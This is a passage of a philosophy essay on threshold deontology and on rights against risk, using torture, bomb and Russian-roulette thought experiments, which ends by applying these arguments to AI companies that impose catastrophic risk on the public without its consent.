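Alexander also thinks that thresholds turn people into resources for others, but he has a different way of attacking them. He supposes, for the sake of argument, an exact threshold of 100 lives for torturing one innocent person and looks for absurd results. Cook quotes and answers three of his cases.

In the best-known case, the threshold for torturing an innocent person is 100 lives, and a terrorist has hidden 99 hostages near a bomb. He would reveal where they are if the police tortured his innocent mother. A man in a wheelchair is far enough from the bomb to survive, though the blast might injure him. The police trick him into moving so close that it would kill him. With 100 lives now at stake, the police are permitted to torture the mother. They do so, the terrorist gives in, and everyone survives. Even the man in the wheelchair may be better off, because he no longer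 risks an injury. The mother has lost her protection from torture because the police put one more person in danger.

Cook replies that the police may not lure the man, since they would be using him as a means to make torture permissible. If 100 lives are only just enough to justify one infringement, they cannot justify two. Cook seems right about the luring, but still accepts that the torture becomes permissible once the man is in danger, so the police gain from their own wrongdoing.

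A better reply is to judge the police's plan as a whole. If the police do nothing, 99 people will die, and the man in the wheelchair is not one of them, so rescuing him from a danger that the police created adds nothing to the harm they avert. The plan saves 99 people from death and one from a possible injury, which does not meet the threshold, and luring more passers-by towards the bomb would not change that. The same reply applies if the police ask the man to move and he agrees, which Alexander thinks he might well do if he expects the police to save everyone.

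But if the man wheels himself into range by accident, whether the police may torture the mother does depend on one extra person. Any exact threshold has this consequence. It is less troubling if the threshold is vague, because 99 and 100 lives would then both be unclear cases, and adding one person would not make a clearly wrong act clearly permissible.

Alexander also imagines 100 hostages hidden in separate places, each with a bomb. The police begin to torture the mother, and the terrorist reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are still in danger, so it seems that the police must stop, having tortured someone to save one life. Cook answers that the torture is a single process, permissible from start to finish because it will save all 100. If the terrorist stops talking after revealing fifty locations, Cook concludes that the torture was never permissible. It would be more sensible to judge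 the police by what they could reasonably expect when they began, since they cannot know in advance when the terrorist will stop talking.

In the remaining case, the police torture the terrorist's innocent brother and sister together because they are unsure that torturing one will be enough. If saving 100 lives justifies torturing one person but not two, whose rights have the police violated? Cook suggests that the wrong is impersonal and belongs to neither sibling. Anyone who thinks constraints exist to protect potential victims will find that hard to accept. The answer is simpler under the multiplicative rule. If torturing each person requires saving 100 lives, torturing both requires saving 200, so the plan was impermissible as a whole and both siblings have a complaint.

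### The rings puzzle

A blog post, *Moderate Deontology Requires Thinking...*, describes another odd consequence. Suppose killing one person is permissible only if it prevents more than 100 deaths. One person is at the centre of two rings, with 12 people in the inner ring and 144 in the outer ring. The person at the centre can kill someone or do nothing. If they do nothing, each person in the inner ring gets the same choice. Each of the 12 who also does nothing passes the choice to 12 people in the outer ring, all of whom will kill.

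For someone in the inner ring, killing would prevent only 12 deaths, so they should do nothing. But if all of them do nothing, 144 people will die, so the person at the centre should kill.

Suppose that some people in the inner ring will wrongly kill. If k of them do, the number of deaths is k + 12 × (12 − k), or 144 − 11k. With four wrongdoers the number is 100, and the person at the centre should now do nothing. Whether that person may stand by therefore depends on how many others will act wrongly.

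The post treats this as a reason to doubt moderate deontology, because it seems perverse that leading others into wrongdoing should count in an act's favour. A reader's comment on the post gives a good answer. The person at the centre only needs to know whether more than 100 people will die, and the wrongdoing matters because it changes that number. It is also not surprising that people in different positions have different duties, since one killing at the centre can prevent 144 deaths and one in the inner ring can prevent only 12. Someone could build the same puzzle for a higher threshold by using larger rings, so it gives no reason to think that the choice of 100 was arbitrary.

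### Consequentialists, absolutists and lawmakers

Consequentialists who always want the best outcome don't need to find a threshold, because any net gain is enough. But they have to compare deaths with injuries and pain, and Ellis doubts that the measurements this requires are coherent. Satisficing consequentialists, who ask only for an outcome that is good enough, have to decide how good is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether they can do so without being arbitrary.

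Absolutists may face the same objection. In a footnote, Ellis observes that killing an attacker to save one's own life is not murder, while killing someone to stop them standing on one's gouty foot is. Many threats fall between these two in seriousness. An absolutist about murder has to explain how serious a threat must be before killing the person behind it stops being murder, and it is hard to see how they could do that without considering consequences.

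A legislature can set a speed limit of 70 miles per hour when 68 would have done as well, because drivers need some number. The purpose of the law still rules out 10 and 200. Ellis wants to treat morality the same way. On what he calls the Legal Model, moral requirements are a residue of the law, with the same aims as legal rules but unsuitable for courts and police to enforce. The line between right and wrong can then be arbitrary within a sensible range, which removes the contradiction.

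A threshold deontologist cannot simply borrow this solution, because they think the badness of the consequences, not a legislator's choice, makes the murder permissible. The model also gives up the idea that murder is wrong in itself, which deontologists wanted to preserve.

Ellis only sketches the model, and it is doubtful that it would yield a sensible range for his own example. He does not specify the purpose of a law about murdering one person to save others. If the purpose is only to save lives, the range should begin at about two lives saved for one taken, as a consequentialist would expect. If the purpose is also to protect people from being killed for the benefit of others, the legislature has to weigh that protection against the lives that would be lost because of it. This is very close to the comparison Ellis thought deontologists could not make.

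### Clear cases

Ellis is right that nobody has a good reason to prefer a threshold of 57 to one of 58, and probably not even to prefer 50 to 500. But threshold deontologists can judge without such a reason that Leona may not kill a patient to save five people, and that Janik may kill a bystander to save everyone from Washington to Boston. Ellis would object that he granted them the two ends of his series only for the sake of argument. However, someone who rejects the verdict about Janik is defending absolutism, not objecting that the threshold is arbitrary, and needs an argument that Janik should let millions of people die.

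The range of unclear cases is very wide. About half of the participants accepted killing one person to save two in Harry's case, and 80% did in the missile case. Nagel suggested a threshold of fifty, and Moore thought that real interrogators would almost never reach the threshold. A person who kills someone innocent to save sixty others might be past the threshold, but they have no good reason to be sure. They could be confident of acting permissibly only if the stakes were well above the highest plausible threshold.

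## Does a constraint still bind once its threshold is passed?

On a threshold view Janik may kill the bystander, but it is less clear whether the constraint against killing still has any force in this case. If it has none, the bystander would have no more protection than a locked door between Janik and the detonator, and threshold deontologists seem to become consequentialists whenever the stakes are high enough.

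### A mixed theory

Smilansky (2003), in *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?*, argues that deontology has to be overriding, so a moderate deontologist is not really a deontologist. In his example, terrorists will destroy a city unless somebody punishes an innocent person. Smilansky allows that punishing the person might be the right decision, but he thinks nobody could make that decision as a deontologist, because punishing the innocent is a "paradigm of injustice". In his view, someone who approves of it is a pluralist, who cares about both constraints and consequences and sometimes lets consequences outweigh constraints. Cook (2017) sets out this example in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate* before replying to it.

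This is partly a dispute about a word, since Janik would face the same decision whatever the theory was called. Alexander's version of the objection is about the bystander who dies. He complains, in a phrase Johnson quotes, that threshold deontologists treat people as "expendable resources" once enough lives are at stake, although nothing about the bystander has changed.

Cook replies to Smilansky that the mixture is very uneven. A moderate deontologist agrees with absolutists in nearly every case, decides how stringent a constraint is before asking what could override it, and in everyday life respects constraints without thinking much about consequences. Cook concedes that Smilansky's label might fit a theory that gave consequences 20 or 30 per cent of the weight.

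Cook argues that in the rare cases that do meet the threshold, breaking a constraint remains wrong to some extent even when it is the right thing to do all things considered. The killing is intrinsically wrong, but the good it does outweighs the wrongness. This position is consistent. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) distinguishes acting wrongly from wronging someone, and Janik could wrong the bystander without acting wrongly.

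Cook thinks that killing remains intrinsically wrong after the threshold is met, but that letting the people in danger die is not wrong in any respect until then. If the threshold is 1,000, someone who refuses to kill one person to save 999 has done nothing wrong, while someone who kills one to save a million has done something intrinsically wrong. Cook's reason is that the theory is deontological at its core, which Smilansky denies. It would be more natural to think that both people have something to regret, but then constraints and consequences look much more alike, and "pluralist" starts to seem a fair description of the theory.

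Smilansky may therefore be right about the word, but to answer Alexander, a threshold deontologist has to explain what difference the remaining wrongness makes to how Janik should treat the bystander.

### Claudia and Janik

Johnson looks for the difference in how Janik ought to feel. She takes the version of the case with 10,001 people in danger and compares Janik with Claudia, a wealthy entrepreneur who learns that giving a million dollars to a very efficient charity will save 10,000 people from death. Janik and Claudia can each save a net 10,000 lives, and Johnson supposes that morality requires both to act.

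Claudia is excited by the chance, gives the money without hesitating and feels proud. Most people would admire her, but they would be alarmed if Janik killed the bystander in the same spirit. Johnson expects Janik to be reluctant, to mourn for a time and to try to memorialise the person who died. Philosophers call what is left over after a permissible infringement a moral remainder. It can include what a person still owes, such as compensation, and what it is fitting for them to feel.

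Johnson distinguishes this feeling from ordinary regret, agent-regret and ordinary remorse. Ordinary regret is too weak, because anyone who hears about the case can wish it had gone differently. Bernard Williams described a stronger feeling, agent-regret, in a lorry driver who runs over a child without being at fault. The driver caused the death and may want to make amends, but did not choose to hit the child, whereas Janik chooses to kill the bystander. Ordinary remorse fits a choice, but it suggests that the person should have chosen differently.

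Johnson therefore borrows the idea of tragic remorse from the philosopher Stephen de Wijze. Someone with tragic remorse feels guilt and shame about what they did, but also pride and anguish, because they know it was necessary. One of de Wijze's examples is a prime minister who wholeheartedly opposes torture and faces a ticking bomb. De Wijze thinks such a person has done wrong in order to do right. Johnson prefers to say they have permissibly infringed a constraint, and regards the disagreement as terminological.

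On her account, the constraint still binds past the threshold because infringing it always makes some kind of remorse fitting. If Janik felt no such remorse, the killing would still be permissible, but Janik would have failed to respect the bystander fully and would deserve criticism for that failure.

### Respect for the people in danger

Johnson also wants to show that Janik can act out of respect for the 10,001, so that the threshold comes from within deontology. She argues that respect includes acknowledging everyone a decision will affect. She thinks this acknowledgment is insincere unless those people's fate could in some situation change the decision. An absolutist can feel tragic remorse about 10,001 deaths, but no number of deaths would persuade them to kill the bystander. Leona's five patients are not enough to change her decision, because doing harm matters much more than allowing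 it.

Absolutists can fairly reply that the people in danger could affect everything else Janik does. Janik might spend a fortune and break any number of promises to find another way of disarming the bomb, and refuse only to kill. It is hard to call such concern for them insincere. Johnson's argument gives deontologists a reason of their own for having thresholds, but an absolutist can reject it without ignoring anyone.

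Johnson's argument also limits what can count towards a threshold. She thinks only people, and to some extent animals, deserve this kind of acknowledgment. She accepts that it might therefore be wrong to break someone's little finger to save a species of tree, unless losing the species would also harm people or animals.

### Can remorse carry that weight?

Johnson concedes that tragic remorse does not affect which act Janik should choose. The bystander dies whether or not Janik feels it, and might reasonably want the constraint to require more than remorse. If remorse were all it still required, the constraint would no longer apply to Janik's conduct.

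A consequentialist can also explain the difference between Claudia and Janik without appealing to a constraint. People who find killing easy are dangerous, so there is good reason to want Janik to hate killing. Johnson allows that consequentialists might be able to reach the same results.

Johnson's account also requires that remorse be fitting only when someone has infringed a constraint or failed in some other obligation. Yet she compares tragic remorse with the sinking feeling of a parent who has to ground a child. Most parents would not think they had infringed a constraint, but Johnson suggests that they may have, and that the situation met the threshold for harming one's child slightly. It seems simpler to say that the parent is sorry to cause pain.

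Remorse is better understood as evidence of a constraint than as the constraint itself. If Janik should feel remorse, it is because of what Janik did to the bystander. Thomson explains moral remainders in this way. Suppose someone promises a banana to each of two people and then finds only one banana. Some philosophers argue that the person must have been obliged to keep both promises, since remorse and amends are fitting whichever promise they break. Thomson answers that a promise gives someone a claim, and that this claim can create a duty to make amends even if the person ought to have broken the promise.

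### Choosing among harms

Constraints affect conduct past the threshold only if they limit what Janik may do to avert the catastrophe. One such limit is that each further killing must meet the threshold separately, and the same rule can govern a choice between a greater and a lesser harm. Suppose Janik can partly disarm the bomb by breaking the bystander's arm, but a smaller explosion will then kill three people. Killing the bystander would save those three as well. A consequentialist would prefer the killing, because one death is better than three deaths and a broken arm.

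But Janik does not have to kill anyone to prevent the catastrophe. Killing the bystander saves only three more people than breaking the arm, far short of a threshold of 1,000 lives. Janik should compare the killing both with doing nothing and with the least harmful alternative that would avert most of the disaster. This protects the bystander even when millions of lives are at stake.

Deciding when a harm counts as necessary is harder. In *Some Ruminations on Rights*, Thomson imagines Nozick arguing that we may take a drug from its owner to save a life only if there is no other way to save it. So people who have plenty of the drug may not take someone else's small supply. Thomson is not sure the rule always holds. She imagines a society of eleven people, one of whom will die without a drug. Eight of the others could provide it only by leaving themselves barely enough. The other two have plenty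 and refuse to help. Thomson thinks it would be unfair for the eight to bear the whole burden, which suggests that they may take some from the two.

Taking a little of someone's spare medicine is much less serious than taking a life. The more serious the constraint, the more a person should be willing to give up to avoid infringing it. A company could not claim that endangering the public was necessary just because the safer method was expensive.

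### Warning, repair and compensation

In Thomson's main case in that article, a child will die without a drug, and the only available supply is in a locked box on the porch of someone who is away. Thomson thinks that breaking into the box is permissible, but that whoever does so must offer to pay at least some of the cost. She takes this to show that the owner's rights still applied, since otherwise there would be no reason to pay.

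She calls for only partial repayment, because saving the child is a burden that everyone should share. The owner should end up paying the same amount as each of the others.

In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson describes duties that come before the infringement. A manufacturer has contracted to supply two companies with 100 widgets each, and discovers it can make only 100 in time. Even if the manufacturer is not at fault, fairness requires it to warn both companies so they can reduce their losses, and to try to buy a release from one of them. If there is no time to negotiate and it supplies the first company, it must not simply ignore the second company's loss.

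People seem to have at least as strong a claim to this treatment when someone permissibly endangers them. They should hear about the danger early enough to protect themselves or object. Whoever creates the danger should keep looking for ways to reduce it, because a risk that was necessary last year may not be necessary now. Anyone who is hurt should get compensation and an apology. These duties answer Alexander better than remorse does, because nobody owes a resource a warning or compensation.

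Nozick relied on compensation too. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Fraser Institute, 2023) explains that he thought a dominant protection agency could stop people from enforcing their own rights in ways that endangered others, but had to compensate the people it stopped. This compensation goes to the people who posed the risk, but it reflects a similar idea, that having a good reason to impose a burden on someone does not settle who should ultimately bear it.

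*Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (Spafford 2025) rejects the duty to compensate. In one case, a computer glitch sends an email that appears to give permission its supposed sender never gave. Someone relies on the email and causes the supposed sender a large loss. Spafford thinks this person has blamelessly wronged the sender, that it would be unfair to make them bear the loss alone, and that they might owe only an apology. That may be right about the email, but the unfairness arises because the glitch misled them, and a company that knowingly exposes the public to danger has no such excuse.

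### When nobody is left to compensate

Compensation might be a debt that follows from a permissible act, or the act might be permissible only if compensation is made. The blog discussion *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* (2013) considers a hiker who uses someone else's cabin. On one theory, the hiker infringes the owner's right and then owes compensation, while on the other, the hiker infringes no right so long as the owner is compensated. One contributor thinks both theories can permit exactly the same acts, but they seem to permit different acts when compensation is impossible.

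Thomson considers a right that includes such a condition. The owner of the drug has a right that nobody take their property without consent, but might also have a second right, that nobody take it without either getting consent or repaying at least part of the cost. The second right is more stringent, so saving the child might override the first right but not the second. If the owner valued the box and drug so much that nobody could repay even a meaningful part of the loss, it would be wrong to take them. Thomson prefers a simpler explanation, that a right is more stringent the more its holder values what it protects. But she does not object to the idea that people have both rights, and she doubts that even the second right is absolute.

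Janik cannot compensate a dead bystander, though Janik could help the bystander's family. If permission to kill always depended on compensating the victim, Janik would have to let the bombs go off. To avoid that conclusion, a threshold deontologist has to hold that high enough stakes override the right to compensation as well.

If an AI company promised to compensate the public for any deaths its systems caused, the promise would be worthless if humanity went extinct, because everyone with a claim, including the victims' families, would be dead. Nobody would be left to receive an apology, keep a memorial or feel tragic remorse. Even a catastrophe with many survivors could cost more than any company could pay. At ten million dollars a life, a hundred million deaths would come to a thousand trillion dollars, several times what the world produces in a year.

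A permission that depends on being able to compensate the victims cannot cover an act that might kill everyone. The company would need a permission that holds even when the harm can't be repaired, and that would take higher stakes to justify. It would also have to meet all its obligations to the public in advance, including any payment it owes people for bearing the risk.

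## Does exposing people to risk violate their rights?

A threshold matters only if there is a constraint to override. When Janik kills the bystander, there plainly is one. But an AI company could train a dangerous system without harming anyone. If people have no right against a risk that never turns into harm, a lucky company infringes nobody's rights, and it needs no threshold to justify what it did.

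To test whether risk alone can violate someone's rights, philosophers use a case in which the risk never leads to harm. Someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, the shooter never does it again, and the sleeper never finds out. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, uses almost the same case and assumes that everyone will think the shooter's act matters morally. Philosophers disagree about why it matters, and in particular about whether the shooter wronged the sleeper or just behaved appallingly.

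The answer may affect whether force can be used to stop someone from exposing others to risk. McCarthy (1997) observes in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that people often ought not to be rude, but that nobody may use force to stop them. Force seems permissible only against someone who is about to infringe a right. According to a research project at Stockholm University, a permissible act can still infringe someone's right, so showing that an act is permissible does not settle whether it infringes one.

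### Rights only against harm

Thomson wrote that it "does not seem obvious" that playing Russian roulette on someone without their knowledge infringes a right. The natural explanation is that people have a right that others not kill or injure them, and if the gun is fired at a sleeping person and doesn't go off, the shooter has done neither. The shooter may still deserve as much blame as a killer, because pulling the trigger was as reckless as it would have been if the gun had gone off. But blaming the shooter for recklessness does not give the sleeping person a complaint.

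McCarthy rejects Thomson's reasons for doubting that there is a right against risk, one of which concerns compensation. Thomson takes a duty to make amends as a sign that someone infringed a right, and people rarely owe anything for a risk that caused no harm. McCarthy answers that a guarantee of payment if the harm occurs already compensates a person for bearing the risk, so the fact that nothing more is owed when no harm occurs proves little. This answer is more convincing for a broken window than for a fatal shooting, since a person who is killed can't collect the payment. Still, it shows that a right against risk need not require a payment every time someone infringes it.

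Thomson also thought that if people had a right against all risks, some infringements would be absurdly trivial. Driving past someone might give them a one in ten million chance of dying, and it is odd to say that this infringes their rights. She considered limiting the right to high risks, but rejected that too. These are good reasons to state the right carefully, but they do little to show that the sleeper, who faced a one in six chance of death, had no complaint.

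Negligence law seems to support Thomson. Adar and Perry, who want to change the law, explain in *Negligence Without Harm* (2022) that a person cannot sue over an unreasonable risk unless it harms them. In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012), the legal scholar Barbara Fried attributes this rule to administrative convenience rather than any deep moral principle. Most lawsuits begin after an injury because that is when someone has a loss to claim for. But drink-driving laws and building codes apply before anyone gets hurt.

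A more serious problem is that, on this view, people learn whether an act infringes a right too late to act on it. Suppose the sleeper wakes just in time to see the gun. According to Barbara Fried, Thomson allowed people to use force in defence of their rights only if they know that someone will otherwise infringe them. The sleeper knows only that there is a one in six chance of that, so it seems they may not use force to defend themselves. If the result decides whether firing infringes a right, the shooter can't know whether it does before pulling the trigger either.

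### Is the risk itself a harm?

If the shooter harmed the sleeper just by putting them at risk, the ordinary right against harm would cover the case. Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that risk is a harm. On this view, exposing people to unwanted risk frustrates their preference not to face it, which makes them worse off even if nothing else happens to them.

Bowen replies that people usually want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm. Someone might hope for snow in the mountains so that they can ski, but if it snows and they never go, getting their wish has done them no good. Similarly, the sleeper would want nobody to fire a gun at them because they want to go on living. They do go on living, so going against their wish not to be shot at has done them no harm.

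John Oberdiek, who also defends a right against risk, argues that risk harms people by taking away their options. If someone lays a trap on a path, other people lose the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps in it. With enough traps, they would have nowhere to go. This seems right about a polluted beach, but it is hard to name an option that the shooter took from someone who was asleep. Bowen adds that babies have no autonomy to lose, yet playing roulette on a baby is surely no less wrong.

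Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), objects that a risk does not interfere with anyone's interests. In one case, Beth fires a revolver at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and doesn't notice. She believes one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. The risk exists only in Beth's mind, so it cannot set back Adam's interests.

Other risks do not depend on what anyone believes. Rowe imagines a machine that spins twenty lottery balls and shoots Adam if it draws number 13. If a perfect predictor knew that 13 would not come up, someone looking after Adam's interests would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) similarly concludes that statistical risk, the frequency with which people in some group die, does not itself make anyone worse off. Regulators often try to reduce this kind of risk.

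Bowen's best argument against counting risk as a harm compares two people who receive the same electric shock, which does 100 units of harm. Beforehand, one faced a 50% chance of the shock and the other a 25% chance. If those risks were harms of 50 and 25 units, the first person would suffer 150 units in total and the second 125, although they seem equally badly off. Finkelstein suggests that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so each total is 100. But then the same shock makes the first person only 50 units worse off and the second 75, which is no easier to believe.

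The shooter therefore probably did not harm the sleeper. Rowe and Bowen agree that this does not settle whether the shooter wronged the sleeper. Rowe holds that Beth wrongs Adam even though her gun could not have hurt him.

### A right against risk

Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, describes how there could be a wrong without a harm. People have an interest in not suffering physical injury, and this gives them a further interest in others not trying to injure them. Someone can violate the right that protects this further interest without doing any harm. A person who plays Russian roulette on someone else may hope for an empty chamber, so the right would have to cover recklessness as well as deliberate attempts to injure.

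In McCarthy's simpler version, people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, and killing someone for certain imposes a risk with a probability of one. McCarthy thinks this right replaces any separate right against harm. It explains why the sleeper may fight back on waking, why the state may punish the shooter, and why it would have mattered if the sleeper had agreed to play.

Bowen sketches an alternative, a right that others not come too close to harming us. A ball balanced on the tip of a cone is in danger of falling even if it never falls, because the slightest breeze would have knocked it off. The sleeper was briefly in danger in the same way, because a slightly different spin of the cylinder would have killed them.

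Barbara Fried doubts that these extra rights add anything. In her view, pulling the trigger is wrong mainly because it could have killed someone. That seems correct, but it doesn't settle who may complain. The right explains why the shooter wronged the sleeper in particular, and why the sleeper, and not just the police, could forgive the shooter.

### The paralysis problem

If every risk infringes a right, ordinary life is full of infringements. A driver slightly endangers every pedestrian, and someone who lights a gas stove slightly endangers the neighbours. If it were always wrong to infringe a right, nearly everything people do would be wrong. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions. The first is that a risk violates a right only if it exceeds some minimum level. The second is that rights are not absolute, and people may infringe them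 if they accept a duty to compensate.

In the 1970s, Nozick found it "difficult to imagine a principled way" for a theory of natural rights to specify which probabilities are too high. He considered letting people impose risks on others as long as they pay for any injuries, but objected that this wouldn't compensate people who live in fear and escape unhurt. That is a fair objection to a general policy, but it doesn't explain the sleeper's case, because the sleeper was never afraid.

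According to Barbara Fried, Nozick ended up proposing to minimise the total weighted amount of rights violations in society. He had earlier criticised this kind of view as a "utilitarianism of rights". It would permit imposing a risk on one person whenever doing so prevented slightly more serious violations elsewhere, and constraints were supposed to rule out such trade-offs.

Barbara Fried argues that other nonconsequentialists have so far either ended up close to cost-benefit analysis or left open which risks are permissible. She doubts that a better alternative exists but does not rule one out. She starts from the claim that imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct, viewed before and after the result. When we decide how to act, almost every option carries some risk and none has yet hurt anyone, so we cannot use harm alone to separate the acts we should allow from those we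 should forbid. Writers who oppose cost-benefit analysis therefore add that the conduct must be faulty, unreasonable or wrongful. Many never explain what these words mean, and when they do, she finds the result hard to distinguish from a consequentialist's weighing of expected harm against expected good.

She illustrates the problem with a vaccine that prevents AIDS but carries a small risk of death. A regulator approves it after weighing costs and benefits, and in the first year it saves thousands of people and kills one. Suppose a court then finds that the company breached a duty not to injure anyone. If the ruling means only that the company must compensate the family, there is no conflict. If it means that the company should never have sold the vaccine, the company needs to know whether to stop selling it now, and thousands of people would die if it did.

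She also quotes Charles Fried, the legal scholar who thought catastrophes lay outside the normal categories of right and wrong. He held that it is wrong to expose others to "undue" risk, and that whether a risk is undue depends on the good to be attained and on the likelihood and size of the harm. He thought it "absolutely wrong" to act against the result of this weighing. Barbara Fried remarks that any consequentialist could accept such a right, because consequentialists would decide what it contained.

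McCarthy replies that a sliding scale applies to risks, so a tiny risk requires only a little good to justify it. The pleasure of a drive is enough to justify the risk to people near the road, but speeding might require a stronger reason, such as a critically injured passenger.

A sliding scale that sets a demanding threshold for killing can also rule out ordinary risks. In one of McCarthy's examples, someone out for a Sunday drive passes Jones's house, which gives Jones a one in a million chance of dying. If we value a life at ten million dollars for illustration, the expected harm is ten dollars. Under the multiplicative rule with m set at 1,000, the drive would have to be worth more than 10,000 dollars to be permissible. If m is one, the drive is easy to justify, but the rule has become cost-benefit analysis. A threshold deontologist who wants both a demanding threshold for killing and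 permission to drive needs some further difference between killing and driving.

### What makes driving permissible?

McCarthy compares the Sunday drive with a game of roulette played on Jones with a gun that has a million chambers. The risk and the pleasure are the same, but most people would allow the drive and forbid the game. McCarthy thinks they are probably responding to intentions, since a driver foresees the danger without aiming at it. The roulette player may not want Jones to die either, but the game is exciting only because Jones might die, so the player is using Jones's danger as entertainment. The driver would happily take a road with nobody near it.

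This explains what is especially bad about roulette, but it can't excuse every other way of endangering people, because a factory owner who dumps poison in a river would also be happy if nobody lived downstream.

One popular proposal is that people may impose risks on those who impose similar risks on them. It comes from George Fletcher's 1972 article *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, which is about who should pay for accidents. Two pilots in the same sky endanger each other about equally, but a pilot endangers the people below far more than they endanger the pilot. Fletcher thought the people below should get compensation for a crash even if the pilot was careful.

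Reciprocity, as an account of which risks are permissible, explains why motorists have little to complain about when other motorists drive carefully. It has trouble explaining why motorists may endanger small children and others who never drive. Mutuality is also not enough to make a risk permissible, since two neighbours who secretly played Russian roulette on each other every night would have no good excuse.

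That suggests the exchange must also bring enough benefits to be worth making. Even people who don't drive depend on ambulances and deliveries, so they may gain more from traffic than they lose. Simons (2008), in *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Tradeoffs*, discusses Oberdiek's proposal to weigh risks against benefits within each person's life, without adding up gains and losses across different people. On this approach, a regulator may not allow a block of flats to be built to a lower safety standard because the danger to its residents brings others great profits; the residents themselves must gain more than they lose.

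This rules out roulette, since the sleeper gains nothing from it. But suppose the shooter leaves a million dollars on the pillow. Some people would accept a one in six chance of death for that, though most would not, and either way the shooter should not have decided for them. A benefit can make a risk reasonable to offer without giving anyone permission to impose it. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits because of the value of autonomy.

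A related proposal is to test whether the risk is justifiable to each exposed person. Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, replies that the answer depends on when we ask. Before anyone knows who will be unlucky, people will usually accept whatever gives them the best prospects, which tends to match cost-benefit analysis. Once we know who will die, that person could reject almost any risky activity, including building a bridge. But Fried accepts that the match with cost-benefit analysis can fail when some people know in advance that they will bear more of the risk or get less of the benefit. The proposal is therefore most useful for risks that one group imposes on another.

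Consent avoids these difficulties when it is available. A researcher may expose a volunteer to radiation that it would be wrong to impose on a passer-by. McCarthy thinks that people should normally ask first, even if an infringement would do enough good to be permissible without consent. The shooter, for example, could have woken the sleeper and asked. People may skip this step if asking would be too burdensome, as it would be for a driver who had to consult every pedestrian.

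The remaining proposal is that small risks don't infringe rights. McCarthy objects that it is unclear where to draw the line, and that small risks to many people can be worse than a large risk to one. Someone could dump a chemical in a pond, giving one neighbour a one in 100,000 chance of dying, or in a river, giving a million people a one in a million chance each. If only the first risk is high enough to count, polluting the river infringes nobody's rights. Yet it would kill one person on average, which is 100,000 times the expected harm from polluting the pond.

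It may be a mistake to measure the minimum by probability alone. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) distinguishes risk as probability from risk as how far an outcome departs from what is normal. One way to apply this is to ask whether the harm would need a special explanation. If a careful driver kills someone, there is usually one, such as a failed brake or a child running into the road. If the gun with a million chambers goes off, no special explanation is needed, because each chamber was equally likely to come up. This test separates the drive from the game better than their probabilities do, and Bowen's idea of coming too close to harm might do so as well. It is less clear how either idea would apply to the river, where someone will probably die even though each death might be a freak event.

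### A few companies and everyone else

Suppose a handful of companies develop AI systems that might kill everyone. If people had rights only against actual harm, the public would have no grounds for complaint until the catastrophe, when nobody would be left to complain. People have the same reason to object beforehand as the sleeper would have had on waking.

Unlike the shooter, the companies do not want the danger and would gladly build the same systems without it. This makes them more like the factory owner than the roulette player. Their conduct therefore shows less contempt for the people at risk, but this does not weaken those people's reason to object.

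The companies can hardly justify the risk by appealing to reciprocity. They may endanger one another in similar ways, but a farmer or a schoolchild imposes no comparable risk on them. The companies' own staff would die too, but sharing a risk doesn't entitle them to impose it on others, just as agreeing to take a turn as the target would not have entitled the shooter to fire at the sleeper.

The companies could argue that the risk is too small to count, since few people would object to a one in a million chance of being killed by a car. But a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people at once is equivalent, on average, to 8,000 deaths. The argument would be stronger if only a bizarre series of failures could cause a catastrophe, but that is hard for companies to claim when their own staff think the systems could kill everyone. If their methods for controlling those systems are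 unreliable, a disaster might not require any unusual failure.

Appealing to shared benefits is more promising, because advanced AI might help nearly everyone. A company would have to show that each group of people it endangers can expect to gain enough, including people who will never use its products. A large total gain would not be enough if most of it went to shareholders or rich countries. Even if the gains were distributed fairly, the companies would still be making the choice for other people, many of whom might reasonably refuse to risk their children's lives for better medicine.

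People who use a chatbot do not thereby consent to the risks of training its successor, and people who avoid AI altogether face the same danger. Unanimous consent from eight billion people is impossible, so the companies might claim McCarthy's exception for cases where asking is too burdensome. But that exception suits drivers because they impose small risks on countless strangers in an ordinary day. A few companies that plan their projects months ahead can explain the danger and ask governments and the public to approve the project. Approval by legitimate public bodies would be weaker than each person's consent, especially for people in countries that had no part in the decision, but it is the closest a company could get for a risk of this kind. A company that goes ahead without that approval infringes the rights of everyone it endangers, and would need stakes high enough to override those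 rights.

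## How do constraints apply when harm is only probable?

Janik knows that removing the detonator will kill the bystander. If there were only a 3% chance of killing anyone, a threshold deontologist would have to decide whether the act would still be justified only if it prevented a full-scale catastrophe, or whether preventing a smaller emergency would be enough.

Absolutists have a harder version of this problem because they cannot appeal to the size of the emergency. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked what someone should do if they think killing an innocent person is always wrong but are unsure whether a particular act would kill one. If any chance of killing makes an act wrong, the paralysis problem returns, and even driving a friend to the airport is wrong. But if an act is wrong only when it is certain to kill, the prohibition hardly ever applies,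 because even a gun held to someone's head can misfire.

The obvious compromise is a cutoff. For example, a rule could prohibit any act with more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person, whatever good it would do, and allow acts below 5% when the benefit is large enough. The 5% figure looks as arbitrary as any threshold for lives saved, but Jackson and Smith object mainly to how the cutoff treats someone who takes several risks.

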